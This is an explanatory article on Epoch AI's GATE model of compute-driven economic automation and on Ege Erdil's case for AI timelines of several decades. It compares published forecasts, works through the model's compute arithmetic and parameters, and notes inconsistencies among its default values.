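# Epoch AI's models of economic automation and the case for AI timelines of several decades

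## What is being forecast, and by whom?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level of ability or economic effect. The published ones disagree wildly. In spring 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thought that AI might overtake almost all humans at almost everything within two or three years, while the economist William Nordhaus still thought that more than a century might remain. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, places himself between them, with a median of about 20 years until the full automation of remote work, meaning the jobs that people can do from home. (A median is the date that a forecaster thinks equally likely to prove too early or too late.)

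Ege Erdil wrote that essay for the newsletter of Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute. Five weeks earlier, Epoch had published GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, which links spending on computing power to automated work and economic growth. Erdil had started that project. On GATE's default settings, the world immediately puts a fifth of its output into AI development, according to the announcement, Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025). Erdil's late date doesn't contradict this fast model, but explaining why requires some definitions.

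### The institute and the authors

Epoch began in 2022. *Announcing Epoch* lists seven founders, among them Jaime Sevilla, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, and states the aim of clarifying when and how "transformative" AI will arrive, meaning AI that affects society as much as the industrial revolution did. Much of the institute's work is measurement. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Sevilla, the director, describes its databases of AI models and hardware and its benchmarks (standard tests). The best known benchmark is a mathematics test that OpenAI commissioned. Epoch AI's *Our funding* shows the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving as by far the largest donor, with $22.7 million in October 2026 alone, and lists work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. The institute also holds some semiconductor and AI stocks. It takes no position on whether faster AI progress is good.

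The GATE paper lists Epoch AI as its author. According to the documentation published with the model, Erdil started the project, built the early prototype and played a central role in developing the main ideas. Andrei Potlogea refined the economics, and Besiroglu coordinated the work. Ho helped set the parameter values, Sevilla contributed engineering and writing, and Matthew Barnett worked on the text and the parameter settings.

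Three of these six then founded a company together. On 17 April 2025 Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Announcing Mechanize, Inc*, presented a start-up that makes simulated workplaces, tests and training data, with the goal of fully automating the economy. They put the market at about $60 trillion a year, the world's total pay. Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, reported in Fortune on 23 April that Barnett had already left Epoch and that the other two would stay "for another month or so". By 5 June Sevilla had written that Besiroglu and three other employees had left, which makes four people, while three signed the founding statement. Erdil's essay came out on 26 April, nine days after the company's launch and, if Fortune's account is right, while he still worked at Epoch.

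The essay does not mention Mechanize, and readers should know about the connection. It could have influenced the argument, though probably not by pushing the date back, since a 20-year wait would not appeal to investors. The company needs ordinary office work to be enormously valuable and still beyond current models because they lack the right training data. It makes both claims in its founding statement, which overlaps with Erdil's reasons for expecting slow progress. But at least his long timelines predate the company. He had given an even later date in November 2023, about seventeen months before it launched.

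### Compute, training and inference

Nearly every argument about these dates depends on the amount of computation, or "compute", that AI uses. The unit of compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. FLOP/s means FLOP per second. One Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10^15 FLOP/s.

Developers use training compute once, to produce a model, and every later use of the model takes inference compute. For example, a language model might have 100 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and be trained on 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words). By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, or 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP in total. Ten thousand H100s at full speed would need a week for this. Using the model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so an answer of 500 tokens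 takes 10^14 FLOP, a tenth of a second on one H100.

Now suppose the developer uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) to turn the model into a reasoning model, which works through long intermediate steps before it answers. If it writes 9,500 tokens of working and then the same 500-token answer, each answer takes twenty times as much computation, or 2 × 10^15 FLOP, even though the model is no larger. The improved answers require this extra computation for every question, which matters a good deal when estimating how many AI workers the world's chips could run.

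Effective compute adjusts these totals for better algorithms. If a new method reaches the same performance with half the computation, a run of 6 × 10^24 FLOP counts as 1.2 × 10^25. Modellers can therefore combine hardware and software progress in a single number, and they usually express its growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), acknowledges that it reduces algorithmic progress to one dimension and misses how an improvement may vary with the scale of computation. Erdil goes further in his essay, where he says he thinks most important software innovations work only at large scale.

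### Four events that share a name

People use "full automation" or "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to mean several different events, and a date predicted for one can be wrong by a decade or more if applied to another.

The weakest of the four is AI that *could* do remote jobs. In November 2023, Habryka hosted *AI Timelines*, a three-hour written discussion between Erdil, Daniel Kokotajlo (then at OpenAI) and Ajeya Cotra (then at the funder Open Philanthropy). He asked in what year AI systems would "be able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs". AI could meet this standard before any employer had used it to replace a worker. In 2025, Erdil recalled the question as covering any job that a person could in principle do remotely, a broader category that includes many jobs people did at an office in 2023.

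AI that *has* replaced remote workers comes later, since firms have to buy the systems, reorganise around them and find enough chips to run them. Erdil's essay falls somewhere between the two. "Full automation of remote work" sounds like a statement about ability, but he mainly measures it by when AI revenue reaches roughly $20 trillion a year, his estimate of what the world pays for such work. Revenue reflects work that AI has already taken over, so someone could accept his whole calculation and still expect the *ability* to arrive years sooner.

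Automating all work is a bigger step still. Remotable jobs account for 46% of US wages, according to the estimate Erdil uses, and most of the rest require a person or robot on site. GATE covers every labour task in the economy and assumes that software can perfectly substitute for human labour in all of them, although in practice, according to the announcement, AI would probably need equipment such as robots for some.

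Forecasting economic growth above a threshold differs from forecasting automation, because automation might not produce that growth. Erdil and Barnett discussed both in *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, an episode of Epoch AI's *Epoch After Hours* dated 28 March 2025. Barnett's median was 10 to 15 years, perhaps less, for AI capable of driving growth of 30% a year, and 20 years or slightly more for the growth itself. The medians differ because he was only 70 to 80% sure that such growth would result, even if AI were as good as humans at everything and cheap to run.

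AI 2027, the best-known of the short timelines, tracks none of these four. Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025) explain in *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* that it is a detailed scenario from the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo directs. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) and the forecasting group FutureSearch give the forecast behind it, which is for the arrival of a "superhuman coder". *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* defines this as a system that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. Only one company would need to have it internally, and the rest of the economy could look as it does now.

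### The forecasts from 2023 to 2025

The table lists each forecast with its target. Where a forecaster gave a number of years, the last column adds that number to the date of the statement.

| Date | Forecaster and source | Target | Median, unless stated | Implied year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 | Kokotajlo, in Habryka | AI able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs | 4 years | 2027 |
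| Nov 2023 | Cotra, in Habryka | Same | 13 years | 2036 |
| Nov 2023 | Erdil, in Habryka | Same | 40 years | 2063 |
| Mar 2025 | Erdil, in Erdil and Barnett | AI able to do any job that a person could do remotely | About 30 years | 2055 |
| Mar 2025 | Erdil, in Erdil and Barnett | GDP growth above 5% a year for a couple of years in a row (US, "maybe global") | About 35 years | 2060 |
| Mar 2025 | Barnett, in Erdil and Barnett | Same | 10 to 15 years | 2035–2040 |
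| Apr 2025 | Erdil | Full automation of remote work | About 20 years; about 30% chance within 10 | 2045; 30% by 2035 |
| Apr 2025 | Jurkovic, in *Comments on AI 2027* | Superhuman coder inside the leading AI company | – | 2028 |
| Apr 2025 | Lifland, in *Comments on AI 2027* | Same | – | 2030 |
| Apr 2025 | FutureSearch, in *Comments on AI 2027* | Same | – | 2033 |
| Apr 2025 | Scenario, in AI 2027 | Same | Date in the story, not a median | Shortly before April 2027 |

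The 2023 rows show the sharpest disagreement, because three people answered the same question on the same day and the longest answer was ten times the shortest. Different definitions can't explain that gap. The 15 years between Lifland's 2030 and Erdil's 2045 are harder to interpret, because Lifland's forecast is for a superhuman coder, a much narrower target than Erdil's economy without human remote workers. Some unknown part of the gap comes from that difference in targets.

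AI 2027's title can also be misread, because every forecaster's median for the superhuman coder was later than 2027. One author, replying in *Comments on AI 2027*, explained that roughly 2027 was each forecaster's mode, or single most likely year, which can fall well before the median when a forecast has a long tail of later dates. Lifland adds in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began.

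Erdil's forecast for remote work has also moved, from 40 years to 30 and then, a month later, to 20. The essay does not explain the last change. He may have had a different target in mind, or the figures may be loose. The notes to Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still 30 years away* list him and Besiroglu as having "2045+ timelines", while the title implies a date ten years later, which suggests the figures are loose. (The host discloses that he has invested in Mechanize.) The difference between 2045 and 2055 is therefore too uncertain to rely on.

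On the Epoch podcast, Barnett asked Erdil why he didn't revise all the way now if every revision makes the timeline shorter. Erdil replied that he wasn't sure he had changed his mind often enough to show a bias. He conceded two wrong predictions from 2023, one on mathematics and one on the revenue of the leading AI companies, and thought the one on revenue was the important one.

### A model that is not a forecast

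A forecast is what somebody expects to happen, with their doubts included. A conditional model shows what would follow if certain assumptions held, and leaves open how likely they are. For example, *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* reports that FutureSearch's median for the superhuman coder was January 2032 within the model and 22 months later, in November 2033, all things considered.

The gap was far wider for Erdil. In the 2023 discussion, he gave a 50% chance that a compute-based model like the one built by Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, would prove to capture most of what mattered. He said that if he were certain of such a model, he would roughly agree with Cotra, whose median was 13 years. If the model were wrong in important ways, he saw no other clear path to AGI and expected it much later.

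To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model's builder gives it a 50% chance of being right, and puts the chance of arrival within 40 years at 80% if it is right and 20% if it is wrong. The overall chance of arrival within 40 years is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, so the builder's median is 40 years even though the model's median is 13.

GATE belongs to this compute-based family. Its documentation says that the model's predictions are "not meant to represent Epoch AI's forecasts" and calls them conditional forecasts. The conditions include that AI improves only through more computation and better algorithms, and that any task becomes automatable once enough of both has accumulated. The announcement recommends reading the results as a qualitative description of how automation might unfold. The later *Epoch impact report 2025* still lists calibration against real-world data as work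 that GATE would need before its predictions were realistic.

The late dates are Erdil's, not the institute's. He writes in the essay that many others at Epoch have much shorter timelines. On the podcast, Barnett called him the most conservative forecaster there, described himself as possibly the most aggressive, and thought Ho was also near the aggressive end. The institute's advisers differ too. Epoch AI's *We’re a team of scientists investigating the future of AI* lists Kokotajlo as a research adviser, and his answer in 2023 was a tenth of Erdil's.

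## How does GATE turn spending into automated work?

GATE has three modules that form a loop. In the first, spending on AI increases the world's stock of effective compute. In the second, that compute trains AI systems to do a growing share of the economy's tasks and then runs them as workers. The third combines AI workers with people and machinery to produce output, some of which pays for the next round of spending on AI. An imaginary planner makes all the spending decisions, year by year.

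The first two modules contain nearly all of GATE's assumptions about AI itself. Together they determine how much more computation it would take to get from the AI of early 2025, when the simulation starts, to AI that can do every task in the economy, and how much it would cost to get there.

### Buying chips

The planner can invest in AI by buying chips, funding research into better chips, or funding research into better software. In GATE, hardware efficiency, H, is the number of FLOP per year that one dollar of hardware can perform. Epoch AI bases the starting value on the H100, which costs about $40,000 and performs about 10^15 FLOP/s. That is about 3 × 10^22 FLOP per year, or roughly 10^18 FLOP per year per dollar.

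Initial spending on chips is $200 billion a year. At that price it would buy 2 × 10^29 FLOP a year of new capacity, twenty times the 10^28 that GATE allows for running AI at the start. Real chip production couldn't expand so fast, since a new factory takes about two years to build and depends on specialised suppliers. GATE represents this with adjustment costs, which make chips more expensive the faster the planner tries to add them. If x is the capacity added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock, then with the default exponent of 4 and a timescale of two years the planner pays

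((1 + 2x)^4 − 1) / 8x

times the ordinary price. Adding 10% to the stock costs about 1.3 times the ordinary price, and adding 100% costs ten times as much. Applied to a stock of 10^28 FLOP a year, the $200 billion buys an extra 130% or so, instead of 2,000%.

Chips also wear out, so GATE removes 30% of the stock every year. Epoch AI takes this rate from the Titan supercomputer, whose 18,688 graphics processors lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. Under the formula above, replacing the lost 30% just to keep the stock constant costs 2.3 times the ordinary price.

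The last constraint is heat. Nearly all the energy that goes into a chip comes out as heat, and GATE caps the computation the planet can support at 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year. That is what the most efficient chips of the current type could do with 1% of the energy the Earth gives off. The cap takes effect gradually (only half of a stock equal to the cap would be usable), and it is ten orders of magnitude above the starting stock, so it has little effect until very late in a simulation.

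### Research on hardware and software

Software efficiency, S, is the number of effective FLOP that each physical FLOP is worth. It equals 1 at the start of 2025 by definition. H and S grow according to the same kind of equation, which for software is

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × R^λ

where R is yearly spending on software research. The constant θ fixes the starting pace. Epoch AI cites estimates that algorithmic progress halves the compute needed for a given result every 8 to 16 months, and the default follows the slowest of them, which works out at growth of 70% a year. The reason, according to the documentation from Epoch AI, is that progress towards automating all tasks is probably slower than progress on narrow benchmarks.

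The two exponents create two kinds of diminishing returns. The first, λ, determines how much research speeds up when more money is spent on it at the same time. Its default is 0.14, so doubling the budget multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.14, or about 1.1, and 70% a year becomes 77%. This default has a rather narrow basis, since it derives from Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho's estimate of 0.4 for human labour in the development of Stockfish, a chess program, which offered by far the best data. Epoch AI multiplies that estimate by 0.35 because extra money buys less than proportionately more research labour.

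The second exponent, φ, describes how improvements become harder to find as S grows. With the paper's value of 0.32, each doubling of S cuts its growth rate by about 20% if spending stays the same. To keep the growth rate constant, the planner has to multiply spending by 2^(0.32/0.14), or nearly five, every time S doubles. For hardware, φ is 0.0769, so the planner has to multiply spending by only about 1.5 every time H doubles, although H starts out growing more slowly, at 27.5% a year.

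Both kinds of progress also have a ceiling. GATE multiplies each growth rate by the fraction of its orders of magnitude left before the ceiling. By default, S can rise from 1 to 10^4, so when it reaches 100, two of the four orders are left and the ceiling halves its growth rate, on top of the slowdown from φ. The ceiling on H is 10^23 FLOP per year per dollar, five orders of magnitude above its starting value. Epoch AI derives it from the physical limits of current chip technology, assuming that electricity costs one cent per kilowatt-hour and chips last ten years.

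The ceiling on S is closer to a guess, as the paper more or less acknowledges. One calculation suggests that image classifiers could eventually need ten orders of magnitude less training compute. Another compares an estimate of 10^36 FLOP for training human-level AI with the 10^24 FLOP that a human brain performs in its first 30 years, which would leave room for twelve orders of magnitude of improvement. A third assumes that the previous decade's progress of four orders of magnitude will be repeated once. The default follows the third argument, which is the most cautious.

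Software progress improves the chips already in use, while hardware progress takes effect only as fast as the planner replaces and adds chips. Suppose the world has 100 units of effective compute, loses 30 a year to wear and buys 30 new ones. If S doubles, every existing chip does twice as much useful work and the stock rises to 200 at once. If H doubles instead, the old chips are no better than before, but the same money buys 60 units instead of 30, so after a year the stock is 100 − 30 + 60 = 130.

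### From compute to the automated share

The planner divides effective compute between training and inference. In GATE, all training compute accumulates in a single run that never ends, so the largest run grows by whatever the planner adds each year. Companies train many separate models, but the simplification shouldn't matter much, because compute has grown exponentially and so the latest additions make up most of the total.

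The size of this run decides which tasks AI can do. Imagine all the economy's tasks in a line from the easiest to the hardest. The automation function gives the share of that line within AI's reach:

- Up to a threshold of compute, the share stays at 10%.
- Above the threshold it rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, so every factor of ten adds the same number of percentage points.
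- At the training requirement, T, it reaches 100%.

The FLOP gap, an idea that Epoch AI takes from Davidson's earlier model, is the distance between the threshold and T in orders of magnitude. The larger the gap, the more compute has to grow for AI to go from doing little to doing everything, and the more gradual automation is.

The default case works as follows. The starting run is 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the estimated training compute of Google DeepMind's Gemini Ultra, or 10^25.7. T is 10^36.5. The distance between them is 36.5 − 25.7 = 10.8 orders of magnitude. GATE sets the FLOP gap as a fraction of this distance, 0.55 by default, which gives 5.9 orders and puts the threshold at 10^(36.5 − 5.9), or about 10^30.6 FLOP. For the first 4.9 orders of magnitude, then, larger training runs automate nothing new. After that, each factor of ten adds about 15 percentage points, and AI can do half of all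 tasks at roughly 10^33.2 FLOP. (GATE also credits a system with up to 2.5 orders of magnitude for extra inference compute, so the training run itself can be smaller than these figures by that amount.)

The initial 10% represents the automation that computers had already achieved, not work done by language models in 2025. It gives inference compute some economic value from the first year. Epoch AI set the figure so that the model would reproduce the actual share of world output spent on computing. As further support, the paper cites the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who found a net change of about 10% in the task content of production between 1987 and 2017.

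### Where T and the threshold come from

According to Epoch AI's documentation, T is one of the settings that most affect GATE's results. Its default value comes from a single source, Cotra's 2020 draft report on AI timelines, in which she used "biological anchors", such as the computation done by a human brain or by evolution, to estimate the compute needed to train a transformative AI system. Epoch AI uses her central estimate, 10^36.5 FLOP, but lets users choose any value from 10^33 to 10^41, a hundred-million-fold range.

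Some evidence supports predicting AI progress this way. Epoch AI points to Hans Moravec, a roboticist who calculated in 1976 that the brain's visual cortex was 1.6 million times as powerful as the computer vision systems of the day. At the rate chips were improving, closing the gap would take about 40 years, and computers did become impressively good at vision around 2016. More recent research on scaling laws, simple formulas relating a model's performance to its size and training data, also shows that compute predicts performance well. But Moravec compared one skill with the part of the brain that performs it. Estimating a single number for every task in the economy is a much bigger step, and Cotra's number was for a system that would transform the world, which might not need to do every task. T could easily be too high or too low.

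The next table shows how the other quantities change when T varies by three orders of magnitude and the FLOP gap fraction stays at 0.55.

| T (FLOP) | Distance from the starting run (orders of magnitude) | FLOP gap (orders of magnitude) | Threshold (FLOP) | Percentage points automated per factor of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^33.5 | 7.8 | 4.3 | 10^29.2 | 21 |
| 10^36.5 (default) | 10.8 | 5.9 | 10^30.6 | 15 |
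| 10^39.5 | 13.8 | 7.6 | 10^31.9 | 12 |

When T changes by three orders of magnitude, the compute required for full automation changes by the same amount, but the threshold where automation begins changes by only about 1.35 orders. This is because the gap between them grows with T. Uncertainty about T therefore affects the date when automation ends more than the date when it begins. If training compute grew by five orders of magnitude per decade, the trend Epoch AI uses elsewhere in the paper, a change of three orders would equal six years of growth.

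Suppose someone wanted to complete a run of the default size T in one year and could buy any number of chips at the ordinary price. With the hardware and software of early 2025, the chips would cost about $3 × 10^18, nearly 30,000 times the world's yearly output of $110 trillion. They would cost about $100 trillion if H and S had each covered half of the orders of magnitude to their ceilings, and $3 billion if both had reached their ceilings. Spending alone can't reach T, so the speed of research in the model matters a great deal.

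The FLOP gap has even less evidence behind it than T. Epoch AI starts from studies that anticipate substantial automation within the next decade, adds a decade of compute growth at the current trend, and arrives at 10^30.5 FLOP. This is six orders of magnitude below T, which makes the gap 6/10.8, or about 0.55. Epoch AI has therefore converted a forecast about time (automation begins to spread in about ten years if compute follows its trend) into the default FLOP threshold, so the threshold isn't independent evidence about when automation will begin. The planner can still reach it sooner by spending more than the trend implies.

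### Digital workers

GATE models separately whether a task can be automated and whether there is enough AI to do it. A digital worker is the amount of inference compute that does as much of a task as one human worker. The number of digital workers on a task is the inference compute assigned to it divided by the compute that one digital worker requires.

The compute needed to run a worker depends on the difficulty of the task. It is 10^15 FLOP a year for the easiest task and 10^24 for the hardest, with the exponent rising evenly in between. Each tenth of the way from the easiest task to the hardest therefore multiplies the compute needed by about eight. The table shows how many workers the initial 10^28 FLOP a year could supply if all of it went to tasks of a single difficulty.

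| Position in the line of tasks | FLOP a year per digital worker | Workers from 10^28 FLOP a year |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 10^15 | 10 trillion |
| One tenth of the way | 10^15.9 | 1.3 trillion |
| Halfway | 10^19.5 | 320 million |
| Hardest | 10^24 | 10,000 |

The world's human labour force is 3.6 billion people. At the start of the simulation, AI can do only the first tenth of the tasks, and the chips could already supply over a trillion workers for those. More chips for inference would add little, because what holds automation back is the size of the training run. The situation is very different near the end. A single worker on the hardest task needs about 32 H100s running all year, or around $1 million of hardware at the starting efficiency, and matching the whole human labour force at that level would take 360,000 times the initial compute. Better software helps here too, since GATE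 counts the requirement in effective FLOP and a doubling of S doubles the number of workers. (The 10,000 is hypothetical in any case, since no system can do the hardest task until compute reaches T.)

Both ends of the scale are loose estimates. For the easy end, Epoch AI used one of the first tasks that computers took over, reading printed or handwritten characters. A neural network from 1994 needed up to about a million FLOP per character, so reading 20 characters a second for a year takes 6 × 10^14 FLOP, which Epoch AI rounds up. For the hard end, it started from Joe Carlsmith's estimate that the human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s, or 3 × 10^22 FLOP a year, and added one to two orders of magnitude because the brain is very efficient. No data constrain the compute needed for the tasks in between, which make up most of the economy's work. Across the allowed range for the slope,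 the number of workers that the initial compute could supply for the hardest task also varies from 100 to a million.

### One scale for every kind of task

The line of tasks is probably the most questionable part of the automation module. GATE gives each task a single level of difficulty and always automates easier tasks first. The planner can choose how quickly to move along the line, but can't automate a task before easier ones, however large the financial reward. The model also doesn't allow new kinds of work to appear, although Epoch AI acknowledges that economists often cite this possibility as a reason to doubt that automation will ever be complete.

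The tasks on the line also have no labels, and according to Epoch AI's documentation, the model doesn't specify which tasks come first. GATE therefore can't be used to date the full automation of remote work, which makes it hard to compare with Erdil's timeline. Remotable jobs earn 46% of US wages, but an automated share of 46% in GATE doesn't mean that AI can do those jobs, because some remote tasks could be near the hard end of the line and some physical ones near the easy end.

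GATE doesn't treat physical work separately, so automating plumbing in the model requires compute but no robots. The paper notes that AI has progressed more slowly in the physical world, and explains that modelling the difference would be speculative because good measurements of robotics don't exist. That is a fair reason for leaving it out, but the omission makes the final stage of automation look easier than it probably is, unless one assumes that the high compute requirement of the hardest tasks somehow accounts for the missing equipment.

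The model has no data constraint either, so more compute always produces a more capable system, even if nobody has recorded examples of the work it is supposed to learn. Epoch AI concedes that this could make GATE's timelines too optimistic, particularly for complex tasks that involve physical experiments, where data is expensive to collect. The omission is striking because three of GATE's authors went on to found Mechanize, whose business depends on the right training data being scarce.

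Effective compute also combines different kinds of algorithmic progress. Epoch AI points out that some advances reduce the compute needed for existing abilities, while others make new abilities possible. Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one, can greatly reduce the compute an existing ability requires, but it does less to extend what the best systems can do. In GATE, however, any increase in S brings T closer. If much of the measured progress in software only reduces the compute needed for existing abilities, GATE will automate tasks too fast.

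A more concrete problem is that GATE leaves out a possible barrier to large training runs. Chips working on the same run have to exchange data, and some steps must wait for others to finish. Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph calculated in 2024 that these delays could severely limit training somewhere between 10^28 and 10^31 FLOP, a result Epoch AI cites as a limitation of GATE. With S at its default ceiling of 10^4 and full credit for inference compute, the run that completes automation would take about 10^30 physical FLOP, which is inside that range. If S reached only 100, the run would take 10^32, which is above it. The last stretch of automation could therefore be slower than GATE shows, depending on where the limit lies and how far software improves.

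### Default values that disagree

Anyone trying to reproduce GATE from the paper will find conflicting default values, because the appendix lists each default in a table and explains it in the text, and the two don't always match. Epoch AI's documentation is a third source for these values.

| Setting | Paper's table | Paper's explanation | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on S | 10^4 | 10^5 | 10^4 |
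| FLOP gap fraction | 0.55 | 0.52 in the heading, 0.55 in the calculation | 0.55 |
| Initial software research spending | $5 billion | $10 billion in the heading, $5 billion in the calculation | $5 billion |
| λ for software | 0.0625 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Most of these look like slips. The table's λ of 0.0625 is outside the table's own range, and two bracketed drafting notes remain in the appendix. Some of the discrepancies also have modest effects. For example, a FLOP gap fraction of 0.52 would put the threshold at 10^30.9 FLOP, about doubling the compute required. The paper's definition of the fraction is also ambiguous, which matters slightly more. The appendix formula measures the gap from the point where AI can do 20% of tasks, but the automation function measures it from 10%. Using the 20% version would lower the threshold to about 10^29.8 FLOP, less than a fifth of the compute.

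According to Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, differences of this size wouldn't change the qualitative insights that the model was designed for, but a discrepancy in the returns to software research could. The documentation defines these returns as λ divided by φ and gives a value of 1.25, while the exponents in the paper, 0.14 and 0.32, give a ratio of 0.44. According to the documentation, progress accelerates if returns stay above 1 but slows down if they are below 1, even as investment increases.

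The discrepancy seems to come from the 0.35 adjustment for the price of labour. Epoch AI obtained φ by dividing the unadjusted 0.4 by 1.25, then paired it with the adjusted λ of 0.14. If the ratio is 1.25 and λ is 0.14, φ should be 0.112, and spending would have to rise only 1.7 times for each doubling of S, instead of nearly five times. Hardware has the same mismatch, with returns of 5.2 in the documentation and 1.8 from the paper's exponents, but both values are above 1, whereas for software one is above 1 and the other below. The documentation lists research returns among the parameters that most influence the results.

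## What does GATE predict, and why so early?

GATE's third module converts the automated share of tasks into world output. On the default settings, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, about twice the peak rates that East Asian economies reached in the twentieth century. Epoch AI considers this "extremely unlikely". Much of the predicted growth comes from a few assumptions about who makes the decisions and what they know.

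### How tasks combine into output

In GATE, output depends on labour and capital:

Y = A × B^0.65 × K^0.35

Y is the world's yearly output. K is the stock of ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines, and starts at $450 trillion. B is a bundle of all the labour tasks in the economy, whether people or digital workers do them. A stands for general productivity, which stays constant. Doubling B alone raises output by 57%, doubling K alone raises it by 27%, and doubling both doubles it. (Users can add land or natural resources as another factor, but by default it has no weight.)

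The bundle isn't a simple sum of workers. It has the form

B = (average of b^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

where b is the number of workers on a task and ρ, the substitution parameter, is −0.65 by default. A negative ρ makes tasks complements, so plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of another. A restaurant with a thousand cooks and one waiter won't serve many more dinners than it did with three cooks. Economists call the resulting drag on growth the Baumol effect, after William Baumol.

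For example, if every task gets one unit of labour, B is 1. Suppose AI then takes over half of the tasks and supplies unlimited labour for them. An infinite number raised to a negative power is zero, so these tasks contribute nothing to the average, and B becomes 0.5^(1/−0.65), or 2.9. Extra chips can't raise B further while labour on the other half stays the same. If the displaced workers all move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks gets two units of labour instead of one, and B doubles to 5.8.

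The table repeats the calculation for other shares, always with unlimited AI labour. The last two columns show the effect on output before any new capital arrives.

| Share of tasks automated | Bundle, workers stay put | Bundle, workers move freely | Output, workers stay put | Output, workers move freely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | × 1.7 | × 2.5 | × 1.4 | × 1.8 |
| 50% | × 2.9 | × 5.8 | × 2.0 | × 3.1 |
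| 70% | × 6.4 | × 21 | × 3.3 | × 7.3 |
| 90% | × 35 | × 350 | × 10 | × 45 |

Most of the gains come late, but the early ones are large by ordinary standards. GATE starts with 10% of tasks automated. If that share rose to 30% in two years and workers moved freely between tasks, output would rise by about half, or 23% a year. This calculation matches GATE's figure for 2027 exactly only by coincidence, because it assumes unlimited AI labour and fixed capital, while in GATE AI labour is still limited at that point and capital grows. But it shows that growth this fast in GATE doesn't require near-full automation.

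The drag depends heavily on ρ, but there is little evidence for its value. Epoch AI started from Knoblach and colleagues' estimates of the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily production can shift from one input to another. These estimates range from 0.45 to 0.87 and describe the economy as a whole, not pairs of tasks. Converting both ends of the range to values of ρ and averaging them gives about −0.69, which Epoch AI reports as −0.65. Users can set ρ anywhere from −5 to −0.2. Across those settings, automating half of all tasks multiplies the bundle by between 2.3 and 64 if workers move freely.

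Even so, Epoch AI found that much stricter bottlenecks usually didn't prevent a large acceleration, and the formula suggests why. With ρ at −5 and 90% of tasks automated, the bundle still grows sixteenfold if every worker moves to the remaining 10% of tasks, but by only 60% if they all stay in their current tasks. Much of the growth that one might attribute to AI therefore comes from the free movement of labour, which GATE assumes by default.

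### One planner for the whole world

In GATE, the planner runs the world economy for the benefit of an average household, and there are no companies, investors or governments. Each year the planner divides output between consumption, ordinary capital and the three kinds of AI investment.

The planner maximises total wellbeing over time. It discounts future wellbeing by 5% a year and assumes that an extra dollar is worth only 37% as much to someone whose consumption has doubled. Both assumptions favour consuming now over investing for richer people later, but the planner still invests enormous sums.

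It also has perfect foresight about how much compute will automate each task, how quickly research will produce results and what the economy will look like decades ahead. To find the best plan, the software starts with a trial division of output for every year and adjusts it until wellbeing stops improving. The plan covers about 160 years, but the software reports only the first 80. The search can go wrong, so Epoch AI's documentation advises users who get a surprising result to change the settings slightly and see whether the result holds.

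GATE holds A constant, so it includes no technological progress outside chips and AI software. Growth comes only from AI, new capital and a population that grows by 0.25% a year. Epoch AI acknowledges that this may make GATE's growth figures too low. If AI could also speed up research in general, growth would accelerate without limit under many settings, and the planner's problem would be very hard to solve.

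### The published results

When it announced the model in March 2025, Epoch AI reported that investment in computing might exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level at the time. Much of this spending comes before AI produces much value, and the planner takes the money partly from ordinary capital. In the default run, AI development as a whole immediately receives about 20% of output. During automation, the economy grows at 2 to 20 times the historical average of 3% a year, or roughly 6% to 60%. Even with modest returns to research, the world accumulates enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades.

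In their June follow-up for Epoch AI, Andrei Potlogea and Anson Ho report that the model's best level of AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, or 24% of world output, somewhat above the March figure. Growth can pass 20% a year once AI is able to do 30% of tasks. "Explosive" growth, which they define as more than 30% a year, requires AI to be able to do 50 to 70% of tasks. These shares include all tasks AI is able to do, whether or not it has taken them over.

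The announcement gives no date for full automation. Seth Benzell, an economist at Chapman University, and Andrey Fradkin, who teaches at Boston University, put it at "2040 or 2035" in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025), an episode of their podcast. They don't explain why they name two years, so this is a rough reading of the default run, not an official result. It fits the announcement's two decades for most tasks, and it means the growth surge begins at least eight years before AI can do everything.

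Changing the settings moves the surge surprisingly little. When Fradkin cut the FLOP gap fraction from 0.55 to 0.40, the threshold at which automation starts to spread rose about fortyfold, from 10^30.6 to 10^32.2 FLOP, but the jump in growth moved only from 2027 to 2028. When Benzell tried the most pessimistic value the website allowed for the compute that full automation requires, world growth still reached 10% in 2030.

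### Why the surge comes within two years

GATE predicts early automation partly because a single planner controls every AI chip in the model's world. The largest training run at the start is 5 × 10^25 FLOP, but the world's AI hardware can perform 10^28 FLOP a year, 200 times as much. With full credit for extra inference compute, the training run needs to reach about 10^28.1 FLOP before automation starts to spread. If the planner devoted all the existing chips to one run, it would reach that level in little more than a year without buying any more. Real developers each own or rent a fraction of the chips and can't pool them, and most of the chips have other customers.

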